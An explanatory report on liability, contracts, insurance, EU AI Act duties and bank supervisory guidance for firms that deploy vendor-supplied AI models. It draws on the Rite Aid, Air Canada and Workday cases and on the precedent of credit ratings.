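Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business customer must evaluate whether the model's outputs suit its purpose and decide where a person should review them. It must also warn its users to check factual statements before relying on them. Anthropic provides the service "as is", with no warranty that outputs are accurate or fit for a particular purpose. A customer with a claim against Anthropic can't recover lost profits or other indirect losses, and can recover at most what it paid in the previous 12 months. As far as the law allows, this cap applies even if Anthropic was negligent.

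The terms make several other documents part of the contract, including the Usage Policy, but do not list system cards. A customer that relied on a refusal rate in a system card would therefore find it hard to argue that Anthropic had broken a promise. The customer might have a case if Anthropic had published a figure it knew to be false, but a much weaker one if the figure was true in Anthropic's test and wrong only in the customer's system.

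OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 is similar. It makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether output is accurate and appropriate for the customer's use, and it again caps liability at 12 months' payments, with exceptions such as gross negligence. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. This would probably help a customer if a feature didn't work as the technical guides described, but it is unlikely to turn a safety score into a guarantee. If an update makes the service materially less functional, the customer's remedy is to end the agreement. A newer version of the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026), so some of these details may have changed.

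OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add conditions for riskier uses. Customers are responsible for supervising agents that act on their behalf and for what those agents do. Customers also remain responsible for decisions they make with OpenAI's financial products. OpenAI states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

Developers do accept one large risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to indemnify customers, or cover their costs, if a third party claims that the model's output infringes its copyright or other intellectual property. Google Cloud offers the same to customers that follow its responsible AI practices. None of these indemnities covers a customer's losses from a wrong answer. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the customer's own application. If one of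 the bank's customers sued OpenAI over an assistant that the vendor had built on its model, the vendor could end up paying.

A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms than these standard ones, but a smaller firm usually has to accept them. Capped liability gives deployers particularly weak protection when the same fault affects many of them. Suppose a vendor sells the same assistant to 50 banks. Each bank pays $300,000 a year, of which the vendor passes $60,000 to the developer. The assistant then misquotes a fee, and each bank has to refund 30,000 customers $40 each, or $1.2 million. If the vendor's contracts also cap its liability at a year's fees, each bank can recover at most $300,000. The vendor could probably pay one such claim without much trouble, but it could owe the 50 banks $15 million and recover no more than $3 million from the developer. It might go bankrupt, and the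 banks would then get even less.

This gives each bank a good reason to test if every affected customer gets a refund. If the fault has a 10 per cent chance of occurring and a test would catch it half the time, the test saves a bank $45,000 on average, even if the vendor pays its full share. But if only one in ten affected customers notices the error and complains, the bank's refunds come to $120,000, and the vendor's payment could cover them all. Even if the vendor paid nothing, the test would save the bank only $6,000 on average. The bank would have much less reason to prevent the customers' losses, even though they would be as large as before.

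### Rite Aid's facial recognition

A disclaimer can determine which of two companies pays, but it doesn't bind a regulator. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition from two vendors to look for suspected shoplifters between 2012 and 2020. The system compared shoppers' faces with a database of images and alerted staff to matches. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, filed a complaint against Rite Aid along with a proposed settlement.

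The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. According to the FTC's complaint (2023), Rite Aid never asked this vendor whether anyone had tested the system's accuracy. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few stores without measuring how often the alerts were wrong, and then expanded. When it switched to the second vendor, whose alerts warned that a match was only "PROBABLE", it again asked for no evidence of accuracy. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

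A simple count of alerts by store would have revealed a problem. One image produced more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. Staff uploaded another in the Bronx in May 2020, and by July it had produced more than 1,000 alerts, over 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles. Rite Aid required employees to record the outcome of every alert, but they did not do so for about two-thirds of alerts. Staff acting on false matches stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, and called the police about a Black woman whom the system had matched with a picture of "a white lady with blonde hair".

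The FTC's summary of the proposed order lists no fine, and Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy. The order bans the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid must delete the images it collected and any algorithms developed from them. If it uses other automated biometric systems to track customers or flag them as security risks, it must have comprehensive safeguards. It must also stop using any system whose risks it can't control.

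Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores, as Alder reported in *The HIPAA Journal*. The FTC said the number was in the hundreds. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations, and the complaint is better evidence of what the FTC expects than of what the law requires. The FTC treated the failure to test, before and after launch, as part of the unfair practice. It brought the case against Rite Aid alone and used the vendors' disclaimers as evidence that Rite Aid had reason to check.

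### Air Canada's chatbot

A deployer can also be liable for a single wrong answer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

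In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It rejected what it took to be Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including C$651 in damages.

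The bank's assistant could easily make the same kind of mistake about an overdraft fee. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning suggests that a general warning to check the facts may not protect a deployer, since the airline lost even though Moffatt had a link to the correct policy. A simple test comparing the chatbot's answers with the airline's published rules would have caught the error.

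But the award was tiny for an airline. A hundred such awards would come to about C$81,000, and most people would not go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. Avoiding claims like this is unlikely to justify the cost of a serious testing programme unless many customers can bring them jointly.

### When the vendor is the defendant

In *Mobley v. Workday*, many people are seeking to bring claims together against the vendor. Workday sells employers hiring software, including tools that screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023, alleging that employers using Workday's platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes.

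Workday was not the employer in these cases, so Mobley argued that it had acted as the employers' agent, and the court allowed him to pursue this theory. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review, says that the court was partly trying to avoid liability loopholes, and that the ruling could greatly expand AI vendors' liability. In May 2025 the court provisionally let the age claims proceed on behalf of a nationwide group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* says Mobley could then notify people in a similar position and invite them to join.

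Workday has contested the case throughout. In January 2026 it argued that federal age-discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, according to HR Dive. Disparate impact occurs when a practice applies the same rule to everyone but harms one group more than others. On 22 June federal judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the claims then before her. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 can continue, as can a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, to flag applicants. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

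Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only qualifications. Lawyers at Duane Morris point out that the June decision was not a final ruling on the merits. By late August 2026 no court had decided whether the tools discriminate.

Losing the case could be very expensive for Workday. According to court filings, its software was used to reject about 1.1 billion applications, though some people may have sent many applications each and most rejections would not lead to a successful claim. A vendor facing liability on this scale has far more reason to test than one that can rely on a disclaimer. A vendor can also spread the cost of a test over all its customers.

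Employers could still be liable alongside the vendor. Sellers reports that employment lawyers and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, hold employers responsible for checking the tools they buy. Federal pressure has since weakened, as the EEOC deleted its guidance on the subject and President Trump ordered the agency in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement. Applicants can still bring their own cases. Employers may also have to provide evidence in the Workday case, because the court found that Workday doesn't control its customers' applicant data. Under Workday's contract, that data belongs to the employer (CDF Labor Law, 2026).

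### Duties under the EU AI Act

Lawsuits divide a loss after it has happened, whereas the EU's AI Act gives each firm in the supply chain duties in advance. A 2026 amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed many of these duties. The Act's "high-risk" systems include those used for hiring and for judging whether someone should get credit.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
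|---|---|---|
| Document a general-purpose model's capabilities and limits for firms that build on it | The model's developer | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system | The system's provider, usually the vendor | 2 August 2026 |
| Test a high-risk system and supply instructions for using it | The system's provider | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
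| Follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it | The deployer of a high-risk system | The same dates |

The first duty may not help the bank directly, because the developer owes the documentation to the vendor that builds the assistant. A tool that only answers questions about fees is unlikely to count as high-risk, so most of the duties in the last two rows would not apply. If the bank repurposed the assistant to judge loan applications, it could become the provider of a high-risk system and would then have to test it. But a deployer that uses a high-risk system as intended has no general duty to check the provider's accuracy figures on its own data.

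Most firms that fine-tune a model do not take on the developer's duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm normally counts as the developer of a new general-purpose model only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Before the guidelines were issued, Williams and colleagues noted that the EU's AI Office expected the duties to cover very few such firms. Computing power is a poor guide to how much safety a model has lost, since even a little fine-tuning on harmless data can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

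Williams and colleagues consider three ways to deal with this gap. One is for regulators to put duties directly on downstream developers, such as testing a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. This would reach the firms making the changes, but they are numerous and varied, and the rules would burden small ones most. Some firms would also lack the access they need to test properly.

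Regulators could instead require the original developers to limit what others can change. That means supervising far fewer companies, but a developer might protect itself by banning useful changes. If the developer's safeguards failed, the regulator might have no power over the firm whose changes made the model dangerous. The third option is to add no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance or clearer liability law, which is the least burdensome but may not be enough.

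They recommend starting with guidance for everyone and including downstream changes in any rules for the original developers. Direct duties on downstream firms would follow only if those firms could still raise risks to an unacceptable level. This order seems sensible for dangers such as help with weapons, their main concern. It would do little for the bank's customers, because a misquoted fee would never meet that threshold. Their proposals also leave out firms that use a model without modifying it, as many deployers do.

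### What insurers will cover

Insurance may not pay for losses that the contracts leave out, because some insurers have been trying to exclude them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. Berkley's exclusion was especially broad and applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

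General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so a bank that had misquoted a fee would probably claim on its professional liability insurance. Berkley intended its exclusion for those policies too. Insurers choose whether to add these exclusions, so a firm should read its policy before assuming that it is or isn't covered.

Insurers worry most about a single fault that causes many claims, the problem Kalinich of Aon described. A deployer's tests do little to reduce this risk, since they can't stop a developer from releasing a bad update to everyone. This may explain why some insurers prefer a blanket exclusion to a discount for careful customers. An exclusion still gives a deployer a reason to test, because the deployer bears the loss.

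Other insurers make testing a condition of cover. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Someone therefore has to test the system before a customer can claim.

### When a test result becomes evidence

A test also creates a record, and a firm may worry about who will read it. If the bank found that its assistant misquoted fees and launched it anyway, a customer's lawyer could use the result to show that the bank knew. Insurers often ask about known problems and may refuse to pay if a firm has hidden one.

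Suppose a fault would cost a firm an average of $100,000 in legal claims if the firm didn't know about it, and $300,000 if it did. If the fault costs $50,000 to fix, the firm is better off finding and fixing it. If the fix costs $500,000, the firm would leave the fault in place even if it knew about it, so a test would only raise its expected legal costs by $200,000. The higher claims for known faults therefore discourage testing when faults are expensive to fix. But many faults in an assistant are cheap to avoid. For example, the bank could have the assistant pass questions about overdraft fees to staff.

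Ignorance is also a weaker defence when a court or contract holds a deployer responsible for what it should have known, so the deployer gains less by not checking for problems. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid "was aware or should have been aware" of the false matches, so failing to count them was no excuse. OpenAI's copyright indemnity likewise doesn't apply if the customer should have known that an output was likely to infringe.

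Some firms have their lawyers run the tests. In *Mobley*, a magistrate judge ruled on 29 May 2026 that Workday did not have to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. They recommend that companies using AI in hiring organise their own tests in the same way.

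This could encourage firms to test by making bad results less risky to hold. But the protection depended on the tests having a legal purpose rather than a business one. A bank that used its results to choose between two models, or to decide when staff should review an answer, might not qualify. Secret results also don't help the next buyer. Workday had published a fact sheet stating that it tests for bias, and the court held that this did not oblige it to disclose the data. An employer that relied on the fact sheet would know that Workday tested for bias but would not know the results.

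Contract terms can also discourage some kinds of testing. OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbids customers from bypassing its safety mitigations. Read literally, this rule could cover a bank that tries to jailbreak its own assistant before launch. A customer that breaks the rule loses its protection against claims for indirect losses. OpenAI is unlikely to pursue a customer for honest testing, but a cautious legal department might want written permission first.

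A firm that tests voluntarily may end up with more damaging records than a competitor that doesn't. Bank supervisors have long reduced this disadvantage by expecting every bank to validate the models it buys and document the results.

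## How bank supervisors treat models bought from vendors

Banking probably has the longest-standing rules of any industry on relying on another firm's model. American bank supervisors have published guidance on checking models since at least 1997, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners how to review credit scoring. The OCC added a bulletin on model validation in May 2000, then replaced that bulletin with broader guidance (OCC, 2011).

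By the 1990s, a small bank deciding on a car loan often bought a credit score from a company such as Fair Isaac, and large banks used models to value securities and estimate trading losses. International rules then let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against those losses. A model that underestimates risk saves such a bank money, so its managers have little reason to look for the fault. If the bank fails, deposit insurers and taxpayers may bear part of the loss. Supervisors therefore wanted somebody with no stake in the result to check the model, and they could press for such checks because their examiners routinely read banks' internal records.

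### The 2011 guidance

In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC expected a bank to treat a purchased model by the same principles as one it had built. Before choosing a product, the bank should get evidence from the vendor of how the product works, what it is for, how it performed in tests and where it might fail. The bank should then validate its own use of the product, because a model that predicts defaults well among one lender's customers may do badly among another's. It should also find out how closely the vendor's data resemble its own situation, and justify any customisation in writing.

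After launch, the bank should keep monitoring the model against the bank's own results. It should also have a plan in case it loses the vendor, which might go out of business, end the contract or stop supporting the model.

The supervisors knew that vendors would keep some code and methods secret. A bank could then rely more on sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs slightly to see whether the output moves as expected. It could also use benchmarking, comparing the output with another model's or with outside data. The supervisors warned that a close match with a benchmark could give a bank "a false degree of comfort". That warning matters more for language models, because two models from different developers often give the same wrong answer.

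Bank supervisors wrote that a model's developer is an important source of information but "cannot be relied on ..." for judging the model's quality.

The guiding principle was effective challenge, which means critical review of a model by people with the skill, independence and standing to get it changed. The review lacks independence if the manager who promised to launch the invented bank's assistant by spring also decides whether it has passed its tests. A reviewer who has never worked with overdrafts may lack the skill to spot a wrong answer about them. If nobody will delay the launch whatever the reviewer finds, the reviewer lacks standing. The supervisors thought the best evidence of standing was a record of reviewers getting models changed.

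Outcomes analysis means comparing a model's output with what happened. For a credit model, a bank compares predicted defaults with actual ones. For the assistant, it could have staff check 400 randomly chosen answers a month against the fee schedules. Suppose the bank tolerates an error rate of 1.5 per cent, or six errors in 400, and investigates whenever staff find 12 or more. If the true rate were 1.5 per cent, chance would trigger an investigation about one month in fifty. If it rose to 4 per cent, the first month's check would trigger one nearly nine times in ten. The supervisors wanted banks to set such thresholds in advance, so that nobody could decide after a bad month that the result was acceptable.

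SR 11-7 may never strictly have covered the assistant, because it applied to methods with a quantitative output, such as a probability of default, and the assistant produces text. The supervisors said in a footnote that more qualitative approaches should also go through "a rigorous control process", but they did not describe one.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

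| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in scope | All sizes, with less expected of simple ones | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Evidence about a purchased model | The vendor should supply test results and limitations | The bank should understand the design, development data and performance |
| The bank's own validation | Expected | Still "an important element", by staff or outsiders |
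| Monitoring on the bank's own results | Expected | Kept as sound practice |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Plan for losing the vendor | Expected | Not mentioned |
| Combined risk of shared assumptions | Banks should consider it | Kept |
| Departing from the guidance | Unclear consequences | No criticism for that alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not foreseen | Excluded |

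The agencies kept the principle that banks should validate the models they buy, but removed most of the detail. A smaller bank may still fall within the guidance if it uses many complex models or does unusual business. The agencies also dropped contingency planning from the guidance. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's memo, advises banks that depend heavily on outside models to consider this omission carefully. Eight weeks after the agencies made the change, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

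The agencies promise not to criticise banks for ignoring the guidance, but in a footnote they reserve the right to act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. A bank that never validates a model can therefore still face action if an examiner decides that the neglect has made the bank unsafe. The promise also brings back part of the legal disadvantage of testing, because a bank with damaging results on file can no longer assume that its competitors have some too.

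Both versions tell banks to consider model risk in aggregate, including the risk that several models rely on the same assumptions, data or methods. If the invented bank used Claude for its assistant, to summarise fraud reports and to write code, it should treat a fault in Claude as a threat to all three. But this covers only the models inside one bank, so a bank can follow either version fully without knowing that nine competitors run the same model.

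### Generative AI after the exclusion

The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's existing risk management should determine what controls such models need. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, also said the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". By early December there was no sign that they had issued it, so its questions are unknown, but an earlier request gives some idea of what they might be. According to regreport.info's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention, underwriting* (2021), five agencies asked in March 2021 how financial firms used AI, what controls were appropriate and what made AI hard to manage. They also asked about the difficulties of using AI from third parties.

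On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026), now acting alone, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI, following an executive order. The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Examiners may judge a system by the consequences of failure, how much it can do on its own and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, the invented bank's assistant becomes riskier once it can block cards, even if the model behind it stays the same.

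Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems. Banks might adapt how often and how independently they test, based partly on how much they rely on third-party or continuously updated models. Monitoring may cover rare, harmful events as well as average performance. The framework describes almost all of these practices as things a bank "may" do. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Prudent banks will probably still read it because their examiners may have read it.

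Federal examiners had begun to raise AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Examiners at state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, can now use a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Many of those banks are far below the $30 billion threshold, so a small bank could face more detailed questions about its chatbot than about its credit model.

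Critics disagree about what the exclusion means. One commentary in American Banker complains that it leaves bankers to sort out the risks of AI, especially agents, themselves. A later article there replies that the agencies left these tools out because no fixed framework could keep up with them, not necessarily because governance doesn't apply. Patrick Harker, who used to run the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, similarly thinks examiners already have some tools they can use (Harker, 2026, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*).

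The reply is correct about the text, since the footnote says that banks still need controls. Rapid change is less convincing as a reason for the exclusion. Rules about a model's internal design would soon be outdated, but the 2011 advice on purchased models hardly depends on design. A bank can test a chatbot on its own customers' questions, monitor the results and plan for losing the vendor, even if nobody understands how the chatbot works.

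### Rules about suppliers

A bank that buys an AI assistant also has to manage its relationship with the company that sells it. In June 2023 the three federal banking agencies issued joint guidance on managing third-party risk. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final guidance on third-party risk management* (2023) lists the stages the guidance covers, from planning and due diligence through contract negotiation to monitoring. A bank remains responsible for an activity it hands to a vendor. Michelle Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor and now its vice chair for supervision, said she could not support the guidance, according to regreport.info (2023).

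The agencies now plan to replace this guidance as well. Their proposal of 11 September 2026 would drop the detailed lists of what to consider in contracts and monitoring, give more weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" and remove the expectation that banks keep an inventory of every supplier (Morrison Foerster, *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). The agencies have extended the comment period by a month, to 16 December (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). The 2023 guidance stays in place until they finalise its replacement.

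The most important change for the invented bank is which suppliers deserve close attention. Under the 2023 guidance, an activity can be critical because of its effect on customers. Under the proposal, a supplier is higher-risk if a disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of the law or materially harm the bank's finances. Refunding $1.2 million in misquoted fees would not materially harm a large bank, so the assistant's vendor would count as higher-risk only if the wrong answers broke the law, which they might if they misled customers.

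British supervisors ask for more than American supervisors now do. Since 17 May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, has applied supervisory statement SS1/23 to banks that have permission to calculate their capital with internal models. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so it can cover a system that produces text. Under SS1/23, a bank that buys a model should satisfy itself that the model has met the bank's own validation standards, check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and monitor the model's performance on the bank's own results. These expectations are close to those in SR 11-7, which American supervisors have dropped.

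The EU and the UK have separate regimes for suppliers whose failure would hit many banks at once, which none of the rules above covers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and have exit plans for suppliers that support critical functions. EU authorities can also designate a supplier as critical to the financial system and oversee it directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on it, although many banks use their models through those clouds.

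The UK's rules for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025, but they bind only suppliers that the Treasury designates. A year later it had designated none, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay. In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act lets federal agencies examine some firms that provide services to banks.

These regimes are mainly about keeping services running. An overseer might ask how quickly a cloud company can recover from an outage or whether it tests its backups, but would not normally ask whether a hosted model gives correct answers about overdrafts. The service could meet all its resilience targets even if an update made every bank's assistant misquote fees.

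### The precedent of credit ratings

Investors have already lost a great deal of money by relying on the same outside judgements, which few of them checked. These were credit ratings, which are agencies' opinions of how likely a borrower or a security is to pay what it owes. Before 2008, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch rated thousands of securities built from American home loans, and gave many of them AAA, the top grade. The company that issued a security paid for its rating.

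Regulation encouraged banks to rely on these grades. Under American rules from 2001, a bank holding $100 million of ordinary home loans needed about $4 million of capital, or 8 per cent of half their value. If it instead held $100 million of AAA securities backed by similar loans, it needed $1.6 million, or 8 per cent of a fifth of their value. A bank that analysed the securities itself and concluded that they were riskier than AAA gained nothing under the capital rules.

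The ratings turned out to be badly wrong. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top grade, AAA, to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83 per cent of that year's AAA mortgage securities. The Swiss bank UBS lost about $18.7 billion on American mortgages in 2007. In its 2008 report to shareholders, UBS admitted that its risk measurements had relied on the AAA ratings and that examining the underlying loans thoroughly might have revealed the danger.

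The buyers trusted the rating agencies, central testers with a good record, rather than simply copying one another. Such trust is often sensible, but the agencies had earned their record mostly on corporate and government bonds. Mortgage securities were newer and had a short history, and the agencies' models gave too little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices. A deployer makes a similar mistake when it takes a developer's results for a chat model as evidence about an agent.

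Some investors examined the loans and made fortunes betting against them, but more checking would not have saved everyone. Many banks with their own models had also made the assumption behind the ratings, that house prices would not fall nationwide, because recent data contained no such fall. Their tests would therefore have produced the same error.

In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the largest economies, published its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (a CRA is a credit rating agency). The FSB asked governments to remove ratings from laws and regulations wherever they could find alternatives. It wanted banks and investors to make their own credit assessments instead of relying on ratings "mechanistically". It also linked ratings written into regulation to herding and "cliff effects",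 in which one downgrade forces many holders to sell at once.

The FSB asked less of small firms. It said large banks should be able to assess everything they hold, but a small bank without the staff to do this should at least disclose how it assesses credit. Investment managers should analyse an asset as thoroughly as its complexity and the size of their stake require, or not buy it. The rule for investment managers would also suit a firm that wants to use an AI agent but can't check it.

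Governments found the principles hard to apply. The United States removed ratings from federal financial rules, as Congress had ordered in 2010, but an FSB review in 2014 found uneven progress elsewhere, partly because firms lacked the capacity to do the work themselves. International capital standards agreed in 2017 still allow ratings, but a bank must also do its own due diligence, which can raise the capital it has to hold but never lower it. Deployers could treat safety claims in the same way. A failure in the deployer's own test would override a pass reported by the developer, but a pass in that test would not override a failure the developer had reported.

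The FDIC, an American bank regulator, is working with trade groups to set up a voluntary body that would certify companies that sell to banks, including those that sell models. The body may become a new kind of rating agency. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) summarises a draft of 21 July, under which independent assessors would check vendors against published standards and banks could look up approved products in a register. The body would also monitor vendors after certifying them.

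Vendor certification could help a small bank a great deal. One good assessment is better than 500 hurried ones, and the bank could use the time saved to test its own set-up. But Clark Hill wonders whether certification will become compulsory in practice and who will pay for it in the long run. If vendors pay the assessors, the assessors will have the same conflict of interest as the rating agencies. If using certified vendors makes a bank's examination easier, as AAA ratings lowered capital requirements, few banks will investigate further.

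### Evidence that supervision works

Outsiders cannot easily measure how well banks validate purchased models, because examiners' findings are confidential. The best public evidence is mixed, and it comes from models that banks built for themselves.

In January 2012, less than a year after SR 11-7 was issued, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model for estimating possible losses on a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which went on to lose about $6.2 billion. The bank had a review process, but the traders wanted the model quickly, and the reviewers approved it after limited testing. The new model cut the estimated risk by about half. The bank's later investigation found that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made the portfolio look less volatile.

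Supervisors with full access find many problems that banks miss. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank carried out 200 investigations of internal models at 65 banks and found more than 5,000 shortcomings. Its corrections increased those banks' risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital they must hold, by about €275 billion. This is evidence that banks need outside inspection as well as their own validation. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) also found that German banks systematically underreported risk with models that supervisors had approved, and did so more when they had more to gain.

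Those banks saved capital by being optimistic. A bank validating a chatbot has less reason to be overly optimistic, though a team under pressure to launch still has some.

Banks complain less about the principles than about how examiners apply them. Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), a joint report with three other trade groups, draws on a meeting of banks, technology companies including Anthropic, and current and former supervisors. Participants said treatment varied by agency, region and even the examiner in charge, and that some examiners treated flexible guidance as a checklist. The OCC (2026) presented the April changes as part of its efforts to reduce unnecessary burden.

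Although these groups have an interest in lighter supervision, they worry that less detailed guidance could weaken banks' bargaining position with vendors. Banks use the guidance to tell a reluctant vendor that their supervisor expects an answer. One participant gave the exclusion of generative AI as an example of a change that could weaken this leverage. Some new vendors also fail to answer a bank's questions because they have never heard of the rules behind them. By this account, when the agencies eased the burden on banks, they also removed some useful pressure on vendors.

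The Consumer Bankers Association also wants supervisors not to criticise banks for failing to obtain information that large AI and cloud companies don't sell to anyone. That seems fair if the bank then limits what the system can do, but it would be a poor outcome if the bank carried on as though it had the information. The trade groups also argue that checks before purchase are becoming less useful and that continuous monitoring should partly replace them. Most of the documented failures of shared models support this, since they began after adoption. Epic's sepsis model is an exception, because a check before purchase would have exposed its failure.

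In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, on the grounds that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). That same month, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said regulators were stepping up their efforts on AI. Formal guidance has loosened while regulators' attention to AI has increased, and it is too early to tell which will affect banks more.

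### What a bank cannot do with a closed model

Supervisors wrote their expectations for models that a vendor could explain if it chose to. A bank that rents a foundation model through a vendor cannot meet some of those expectations.

| What supervisors have expected | The difficulty with a closed model | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the design and development data | The developer keeps most of this secret | Tests of behaviour, including reworded questions |
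| Check that the data resemble the bank's customers | The bank can't see the data | A test set taken from the bank's own queries |
| Validate material changes before they take effect | The developer, host or vendor may not announce them | A fixed version, a contractual right to notice and regular retesting |
| Benchmark against another model | Different models share errors | Comparison with the fee schedule or an expert's answers |
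| Keep enough knowledge in-house to manage without the vendor | The bank can't rebuild the model | A tested alternative, or trained staff who can take over |
| Consider the combined risk of shared assumptions | The bank can't see what its competitors use | A supervisor's survey of every bank |

In the first row, even the developer may be unable to provide what SR 11-7 called for. A reviewer can ask why each variable is in a credit model, but nobody can go through a foundation model's weights that way. The agencies partly allowed for this in SR 26-2 by accepting that benchmarking or measures of interpretability may be more practical than evaluating a model's theory. They wrote this for other kinds of model, but it fits language models at least as well.

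Sensitivity analysis also needs adapting. With a credit model, a reviewer raises an applicant's income by 1 per cent and expects a small change in the score. With the assistant, the reviewer could run two tests without access to the weights. The first is to ask about the same overdraft fee in twenty ways and expect the same figure each time. The second is to change the fee in the documents and expect every answer to change with it. If some answers kept the old figure, the model would be using something other than the bank's documents.

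An open-weight model solves part of the problem, because a bank that downloads the weights can keep the same version for years and the developer can't withdraw it. The bank still won't know what data the developer used, and it takes on the work of running the model safely.

For the rest, banks would have to rely on somebody with more access. A government institute or an independent auditor could examine a model under a confidentiality agreement and publish what it tested, in which configuration and with what result. Banks could also pool their own results, since the proposed third-party guidance would allow them to check suppliers jointly through a consortium. In the simple model of herding, sharing test results helped firms much more than seeing one another's choices. Each bank would also learn when another had tried the assistant and rejected it.

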